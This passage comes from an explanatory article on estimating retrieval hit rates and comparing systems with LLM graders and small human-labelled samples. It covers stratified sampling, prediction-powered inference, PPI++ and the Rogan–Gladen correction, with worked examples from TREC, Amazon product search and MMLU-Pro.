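Passages from the same question are also not independent. A team that labelled all ten passages for each of 15 questions would have 150 labels but only 15 questions, so the margin on the hit rate would be about ±22 points. Fiedler estimates uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws from the sample and recalculates the result, and advises redrawing the unit that matches the evaluation design. For a hit rate, that unit is the whole question. If many questions come from the same few conversations, redrawing whole conversations is safer.

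### Checking the grader's misses

Labelling only the accepted questions would show that 74.8% of all questions are real hits that the grader accepted, but not how many real hits it rejected. Without labels on the 150 rejected questions, the true hit rate could be anywhere from 74.8% to 89.8%, before allowing for sampling error.

In the example, the rejected questions add only 0.6 points, but they would add more if the grader were stricter. If people had found 20 real hits among the 50 they checked, the estimate would be 80.8%. The OpenAI models that Saha and colleagues tested, for example, rejected about 40% of the relevant articles, and Indeed's model missed more than a quarter of the fixable records. With either grader, checking only the accepted cases would lower the estimate, even though the raw rate might already have been too low.

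If none of the 50 were real hits, the rate could still be up to about 6%, or nine of the 150 questions. That would change the hit rate by less than one point, so 50 labels are plenty here. They would be less adequate for a weak retriever with 600 rejected questions, where the same 6% would be 36 questions, or 3.6 points.

### What zero errors in 100 labels proves

The 6% comes from the rule of three. If people find no errors in n randomly chosen cases, the true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because a grader with an error rate of 3% would make no mistakes in 100 cases about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is 0.048.

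If people had confirmed all 100 of the accepted questions they labelled, the share of wrong "hit" verdicts would be below about 3%, so at most about 25 of the 850 would be false hits. The usual formula for the margin of error doesn't work here because it gives ±0 when the sample contains no errors. A Wilson interval or the rule of three gives a sensible limit.

This result limits the errors among the grader's "yes" verdicts, which is not the same as limiting its false-positive rate. If the 150 rejected questions were all real misses, 25 false hits would bring the total to 175, and the grader would have accepted 14% of them. As with any precision figure, 100 correct verdicts on a good retriever do not show that the grader will be reliable on a worse one.

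### How many labels, and where to put them

Halving the margin takes about four times as many labels. The next table applies the error rates from the example to 10,000 graded questions, with two-thirds of the labels on accepted questions.

| Human labels | Margin with the grader | Margin with labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | ±5.5 points | ±6.9 points |
| 600 | ±2.8 points | ±3.4 points |
| 2,400 | ±1.5 points | ±1.7 points |

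With 150 human labels, grading 10,000 questions instead of 1,000 narrows the margin only from ±5.8 to ±5.5 points. Once a team has about a thousand verdicts, adding labels narrows the margin much more than adding verdicts. A team needs thousands of labels to detect a two-point change in its hit rate, unless it can compare two systems on the same questions, which the next section discusses.

The team can also make the estimate somewhat more precise by dividing the 150 labels better. In the original example, the accepted questions contributed 44 times as much variance as the rejected ones, so some of the 50 labels on rejected questions would have been more useful on accepted ones.

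| Accepted questions labelled | Rejected questions labelled | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | ±6.6 points |
| 100 | 50 | ±5.8 points |
| 128 | 22 | ±5.3 points |
| 136 | 14 | ±5.2 points |

The third row is proportional allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size. The last row is Neyman allocation, which also gives more labels to the group with the more variable answers. It has the smallest possible variance, but it barely improves on the proportional split and requires knowing the error rates in advance. It also leaves only 14 labels for the rejected questions. Even if none of those 14 were a real hit, up to about a fifth of the rejected questions could still be hits, which would add three points to the hit rate.

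An equal split is a poor choice because it does little better than 150 labels with no grader. Choi and colleagues found something similar when they estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, which they already knew to be 80.5%. They grouped the answers by GPT-5.5's stated confidence and ran 5,000 simulated audits, drawing 200 labels in each. The typical error was 4.6 points when they divided the labels equally among the groups, 2.5 with proportional allocation and 2.4 with Neyman allocation. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so dividing the labels equally was worse than not grouping the answers at all.

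A reasonable plan is to start from the proportional split and move some labels to the smaller group if it would otherwise get fewer than about 30. The example's split of 100 and 50 moves more labels than this plan requires. That makes the estimate half a point less precise, but the team learns more about how often the grader rejects real hits.

### Stratified sampling on TREC passages

The retrieval check used stratified sampling, with the grader's two verdicts as the strata. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (ECIR 2026), Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues measured how many human labels stratified sampling saves. They used the 2019 and 2020 TREC Deep Learning passages and a sample of about 15,000 query-document pairs from the TREC Robust 2004 collection. Three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 30B, graded everything with a version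 of the UMBRELA prompt.

Because TREC's assessors had already labelled these pairs, the researchers could simulate the labelling. Their procedure chooses a stratum with probability proportional to its size, draws one pair from it and looks up the human label. It then recalculates the estimate and its interval, and repeats these steps until the 95% margin is 0.05 or less. They ran each simulation ten times and averaged the number of labels used.

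To choose the strata, they tested which information about a verdict best predicted whether it was wrong. The verdict itself was the best single predictor for every model and collection, well ahead of the probability the model assigned to it. This fits the earlier finding that graders are almost as confident in wrong verdicts as in right ones.

Stratified sampling needed up to 85% fewer labels than simple random sampling to estimate the grader's mean absolute error, the average distance between its grade and the human grade. The largest saving was for Qwen on Robust 2004, where the number of labels fell from about 824 to 115. This required six strata based on both the verdict and its probability. Any team can use strata based on the verdict alone, which reduced the number of labels by between 12% (Mistral on the 2019 passages) and 76% (Llama on Robust 2004).

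Those 115 labels were used to measure how far the grader's grades were from human ones, not how many documents were relevant or how good a search system was. The margin of 0.05 is in grade units, so it doesn't correspond to five percentage points of recall.

For Cohen's kappa, stratifying by verdict saved at most 20% of the labels on the Deep Learning passages. On Robust 2004 it increased the number of labels needed. Mistral needed about 3,000 with two strata, compared with 1,300 for simple random sampling. Merlo and colleagues attribute this to very uneven strata, because the models marked more than 85% of the pairs irrelevant and the method used for kappa needs a fair number of labels from every stratum.

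The stopping rule can also end a run too early, because the interval looks narrower than it should when the first few labels in a stratum happen to agree with the grader. A team can avoid this problem by fixing the number of labels in advance. The paper reports average estimates close to the true values, but not how often the intervals contained those values.

Savings on a hit rate are likely to be smaller than 85%. The retrieval check used 150 human labels, and a team with no grader would need about 213 to get the same precision, so the grader's verdicts saved 30%. Proportional allocation would have raised the saving to about 41%. A more accurate grader would save more, because the human labels within each group would be nearly all the same.

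## Amazon product search and MMLU-Pro: comparing systems with few labels

Teams usually measure recall to choose between systems, so they have to measure it again for every new version. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is another way to combine a grader's verdicts with a small labelled sample. Amazon used it to compare three versions of a product search with 100 labelled queries. But the labels need to come from the system being measured. In a test on exam questions, correcting two models' scores with labels from only one of them made the better model look 33 points worse.

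### How prediction-powered inference works

Suppose a team runs 1,100 questions through its retriever, an LLM grader judges them all, and people label a random 100. These figures are invented:

- On the 1,000 unlabelled questions, the grader reports a hit rate of 85%.
- On the 100 labelled questions, the grader reports 80% and people find 70%.

The grader was ten points too high on the labelled questions, so the team subtracts ten points from 85% and gets 75%. In general:

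PPI estimate = grader's average on the unlabelled questions + average of (human label − grader's verdict) on the labelled questions

The human labels alone would give 70%. The grader accepted 80% of the labelled questions and 85% of the others, so the labelled questions were probably harder than usual. PPI corrects for this and gives a higher figure.

The margin of error depends on how consistent the gap is. Suppose the grader accepted 11 misses and rejected one real hit among the 100 labelled questions. The gap then has a variance of 0.12 − 0.10², or 0.11, and the variance of the estimate is:

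0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 1,000 + 0.11 ÷ 100 = 0.00123

That is a margin of ±6.9 points, compared with ±9.0 for the human labels alone.

With a poor grader, the gap between its grades and the human labels can vary more than the labels themselves, and PPI then gives a wider interval than the labels alone. For the votes between Claude Opus 4 and other models described in the previous section, Chen and colleagues got 90% intervals 35 to 44 points wide from PPI, while the labels alone would have given 24 to 26.

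A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the grader a weight, λ:

PPI++ estimate = human average on the labelled questions + λ × (grader's average on the unlabelled questions − grader's average on the labelled questions)

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary PPI estimate, 75%, and a weight of 0 gives the human average, 70%. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, so the team can choose the one with the smallest variance. For yes-or-no verdicts, the best weight is:

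λ = (share of real hits among "yes" verdicts − share among "no" verdicts) × unlabelled questions ÷ all questions

In the example, people confirmed 69 of the 80 "yes" verdicts and found one real hit among the 20 "no" verdicts. The weight is (0.8625 − 0.05) × 1,000/1,100 ≈ 0.74, and the estimate is 70 + 0.74 × 5 = 73.7%, ±6.6 points. If the grader were guessing, the share of real hits would be about the same in both groups, the weight would be close to zero, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human labels.

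Weighting by verdict, the method from the previous section, also gives 73.7%. The advantage of PPI++ is that it also works when a question's score is a fraction or a probability.

Researchers had applied PPI to retrieval before Amazon did. Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, trained small graders for retrieval-augmented generation and used PPI with a few hundred human labels to compute confidence intervals for the graders' scores. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.*, found that PPI intervals for a BM25 search were reliable with 20 to 40 labelled queries, though not always narrower than intervals from the labels alone.

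### Three versions of a product search

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) describes an Amazon shopping application in India. Many of its users mix English with Hindi words in Latin script, which the search engine handled poorly. Amazon had Claude 3 Sonnet rewrite the queries in two ways. Version 1 translated them into English and corrected mistakes. Version 2 also kept Indian terms such as "kurti" that appear in the product catalogue. The team had only a few days of engineers' time to check the results before a Diwali sale.

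The measure was precision@K, the share of the first K results that are relevant. People label one product at a time, but precision@K is a figure for the whole query. For a labelled query the arithmetic is simple: three relevant products out of four make 75%. The grader, however, gives each product a probability of being relevant. PRECISE lists every combination of relevant and irrelevant products, works out its probability and precision, and averages them. Suppose the grader gives two products probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4:

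| First product | Second product | Probability | Precision@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Relevant | 0.36 | 100% |
| Relevant | Irrelevant | 0.54 | 50% |
| Irrelevant | Relevant | 0.04 | 50% |
| Irrelevant | Irrelevant | 0.06 | 0% |

The weighted average, 65%, is the grader's score for the query in the PPI++ formula. Products outside the first K can't affect the result, so there are only 2ᴷ combinations to list, even in a catalogue of millions. For precision@K, the weighted average equals the plain average of the probabilities, so only other measures require listing the combinations.

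Divekar and Majumder first tested the method on ESCI, a public Amazon dataset of difficult shopping queries, where they knew the true precision@4. With 30 labelled queries alone, the standard error of the estimate was 4.45 percentage points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50. Reaching 3.50 with labels alone would have taken about 49 queries, so Sonnet's grading, which cost $946, replaced about 19 labelled queries. The cheaper Claude 3 Haiku reduced the error to 3.86 for $79, replacing about ten.

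The size of the gain is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 4.45 for Sonnet with the same 60,000 queries, which would mean no gain. The standard errors seem to come from 50 random draws of labelled queries, so chance could easily shift each one by 10%, but this would explain only part of the discrepancy. The test was also easier than real search, since it left out products that only partly matched the query.

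In production, people spent two hours labelling the top results for 100 queries, and Sonnet judged another 8,400. The table shows precision@4 when partial matches count as irrelevant. Amazon disguised the absolute levels, so the differences are more informative.

| | Original queries | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Grader alone | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
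| PPI++ | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| Daily sales in the live test | baseline | +4.07% | +1.74% |

PPI++ ranked version 1 first, version 2 second and the original queries last, and the live test confirmed that order. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports that the grader's uncorrected scores could not separate the three because its bias inflated them all by similar amounts. In the table, the grader does score both rewrites about two points above the original queries, but it puts version 2 slightly ahead of version 1.

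This comparison gives PPI++ limited support. The paper reports precision for the first one, two and four results, under a strict and a loose definition of relevance. PPI++ matched the live test's order in three of these six cases, while the human labels alone matched it in all six. The PPI++ estimates for the two rewrites never differed by more than 0.9 points, a very small gap for 100 labelled queries, and the paper gives no intervals for these figures. The evidence that rewriting helped is stronger, because both rewrites beat the original by about 3 to 5 points in every case. The live test measured sales, not relevance, and its second version included an extra rule for correcting words.

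The two definitions of relevance show why correction matters. The grader was prompted to accept partial matches, so its figure of 82% for the original queries was far above the human figure under the strict definition, but it was 11 points below the human figure under the loose one. PPI++ lowered the estimate under the strict definition and raised it under the loose one.

### From precision@K to a hit rate

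Divekar notes that Amazon tested the method only on precision@K. To use the method for a hit rate, a team needs one human label for each question in the labelled sample, recording whether the retrieved passages are sufficient. It also needs one grader score for every question, calculated the same way whether or not the question is labelled.

If the grader judges all the passages together, its verdict is that score. If it gives each passage a probability, the chance of at least one sufficient passage is:

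1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, this is 94%. Unlike the average used for precision@K, the formula assumes that the passages are independent, which is often untrue. It also misses answers spread across several passages. These faults make the grader's scores less accurate, which widens the interval, but they do not bias the PPI estimate, because the human labels measure the resulting gap.

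A hit rate also needs more labelled questions than precision@K, because each question is either a success or a failure. In Amazon's test with 30 queries, the true precision@4 was about 90% and the standard error from labels alone was 4.45 points. A hit rate of 90% on 30 queries would have a standard error of about 5.5 points.

### Comparing retrievers on the same questions

A team can detect much smaller differences if it runs both retrievers on the same questions. Suppose the old retriever succeeds on 75% of questions and the new one on 77%. If the team labelled a separate random sample for each, it would need about 3,500 questions per retriever to measure the difference to within ±2 points.

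Now suppose people label the results of both retrievers for the same questions, and the outcomes differ on only 6% of them. The new retriever alone succeeds on 4%, and the old one alone on 2%. About 570 questions then give the same margin, because the 94% with matching outcomes add almost nothing to the variance. If both retrievers return the same passages for a question, one label covers both.

PPI works on these differences too. Each question gets a human score of 1 if only the new retriever succeeded, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. The grader's verdicts give a second score on the same scale, and the team puts both into the formula. Some grading errors cancel out. If both retrievers return the same bad passage and the grader accepts it both times, the difference stays at zero. Fiedler advises keeping both systems' results for each question together when calculating the interval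 by resampling.

### One labelled sample for two models

Labelling every system's results is expensive. A cheaper option is to measure the grader's error on one system and apply the correction to the next. Lee and colleagues showed that the Rogan–Gladen correction allows this if the grader's error rates stay the same. Fiedler used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro to test what happens when those rates change.

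Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions and wrote out their reasoning. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer, without seeing the final answer. The labels came from the answer key. Fiedler used a random third of the questions to measure the graders' errors and the rest to estimate accuracy. In biology, that meant 239 labelled questions and 478 others.

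The graders' values of J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) were as follows:

| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The next table gives each method's estimate of this difference in points, with 95% intervals in brackets. A negative estimate means the method wrongly put Qwen ahead.

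| Method and source of labels | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts, no labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's answers only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own answers | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, each model's own answers | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

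The shared correction, based on Qwen's answers, increased the raw error, and its intervals exclude both the true difference and any result in Gemma's favour. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoided false confidence, but their intervals are too wide to use. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right. It used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, because Fiedler labelled half as many questions for each model.

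PPI++ still overestimated Gemma's lead by about ten points. When J is low, PPI++ relies mainly on the labelled answers, and the random third of the questions with labels probably happened to favour Gemma. Both graders used the same split, so their similar results aren't independent evidence.

In mathematics, Gemma's true lead over Qwen was only 0.3 points. The shared correction instead put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with Mistral Large as grader and by 5.7 with Gemma 4, and neither interval included zero. PPI++ put Qwen ahead by less than a point, and its intervals contained the true difference.

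Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference with an interval. A clear difference, as in biology, is a reason not to share labels between systems. But an interval that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing them, because in mathematics the intervals included zero for both graders and the shared correction still failed.

### Why the error grows as J falls

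The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, which restores a real difference between two systems to its full size. But it also enlarges any difference that exists only because the grader treats the two systems differently. If a team corrects system A with error rates measured on system B, the error in A's corrected rate is:

[θ × (sensitivity on A − sensitivity on B) − (1 − θ) × (specificity on A − specificity on B)] ÷ J

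Here θ is A's true rate and J is the grader's value on B. In biology, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its specificity was low on both, at 39.5% for Qwen and 34.8% for Gemma. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%, so the numerator is about −17 points, and dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38 gives a predicted error of −46 points. The shared correction put Gemma's accuracy at 24%, even lower than predicted, probably because of chance in the labelled sample.

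Two retrievers can cause the same problem if the wrong passages from one are more convincing. Suppose the old retriever returns off-topic passages when it fails, while the new one returns passages on the right topic that lack the answer. These figures are invented:

| | Old retriever | New retriever |
|---|---|---|
| True hit rate | 70% | 65% |
| Real hits the grader accepts | 95% | 95% |
| Misses the grader accepts | 10% | 40% |
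| Reported hit rate | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| Corrected with the old retriever's labels | 70% | 77.4% |
| Corrected with its own labels | 70% | 65% |

The new retriever is five points worse, but the shared correction makes it look seven points better, an error of 12 points with J at 0.85. If the grader accepted only 70% of real hits, along with 20% of the old retriever's misses and 50% of the new one's, J would be 0.5 and the error would be 21 points. PPI has the same weakness. On the old retriever, the grader's labels and the human labels differ by only half a point on recall, and applying that correction to the new retriever gives an estimate of 76.3%.

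Such differences are likely in practice. The OpenAI graders that Saha and colleagues tested wrongly accepted about twice as many articles near the top of a ranking as near the bottom. A retriever that used the grader to choose its passages is an extreme case, because the irrelevant passages it returns are ones the grader rates highly.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues ranked nine mock systems well using one set of 300 labels. But they drew the wrong passages in the same way for all nine systems and varied only the number of wrong passages, so their test could not reveal this problem.

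### How many labels a grader can save

Even with labels from the right system, a grader can replace only some of the human work. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit for yes-or-no verdicts. However many verdicts a team collects, an unbiased method can make each human label worth at most:

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half when the grader agrees with people no more often than the system being judged succeeds, provided it agrees at least half the time. One label is then worth at most two, so the grader can save no more than half of the labelling.

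If a retriever succeeds on 95% of questions, someone who calls every search a hit is right 95% of the time. A grader that agrees with people on 93% of questions is less accurate than that, so we can't learn much from its verdicts about which searches failed.

The next table applies the formula to Gemini's error rates on Google's 115 hard cases, assuming those rates stay the same and the team has unlimited verdicts.

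| True hit rate | Most that one human label can be worth |
|---|---|
| 60% | 3.8 labels |
| 75% | 3.2 labels |
| 90% | 2.1 labels |
| 95% | 1.6 labels |

The grader saves the most human labelling when the retriever is mediocre, and less as the retriever improves. Only the last row meets the condition for the proven limit of two, because Gemini would agree with people about 93% of the time.

Dorner and colleagues found smaller reductions in labelling in practice. On MMLU, an older set of multiple-choice questions, using a judge cut the number of human labels needed by less than half, and often by much less, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the probability that a judge assigned to an answer, instead of a yes or no, helped a little. They also show that high agreement between the judge and human labels doesn't guarantee that fewer labels are needed.

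The limit of two doesn't hold if judging is much easier than the task, as it may be in retrieval when the grader has a reference answer. If a grader makes half as many mistakes as the system it judges, the limit rises to four.

### Choosing a method

When people have labelled a random sample of the system's own results, PPI++ and weighting by verdict are the best methods for estimating a hit rate. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, these two are equally precise, ordinary PPI is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise. In simulations with 2,000 cases and between 20 and 200 labels, PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than ordinary PPI intervals. When the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

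If the grader uses a scale, such as UMBRELA's 0 to 3, a single weight may waste information. Moving from 0 to 1 might barely change the probability that a passage is sufficient, while moving from 1 to 2 changes it a lot. Chen and colleagues got narrower intervals in such cases by estimating the average human label separately for each grade.

Rogan–Gladen is worth considering when the labels come from a different set of results, provided the grader's error rates are the same on both sets. Fiedler argues that teams can't assume this, but doesn't dispute Lee and colleagues' mathematics. Checking the error rates requires labels from each system, so sharing labels then saves much less work. Fiedler accepts that a team can share labels in later evaluations once it has shown that the error rates are stable for a particular grader and set of systems.

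For retrieval, the condition is most plausible when the retriever stays the same and only the mix of questions changes, such as from one month to the next. Even then, a batch of harder questions could bring more convincing wrong passages. The condition is least plausible when the retriever is new, which is when a team most wants to reuse its old labels. Fiedler's biology result strongly supports labelling the new system's results, even if the budget allows only half as many labels for each system.

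If J is low or the hit rate is very high, an estimate from the human labels alone may be almost as precise as any corrected one, and it is easier to explain. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another method, which builds the grader's true- and false-positive rates into a constrained statistical model. It could suit a team that already has reliable limits on those rates.

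Most of these methods require the team to decide how to choose cases for labelling before seeing any results. If a team using the ordinary formulas keeps labelling until one retriever scores higher, the interval will overstate how certain the result is. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that newer versions of PPI can handle labels collected in response to earlier ones.
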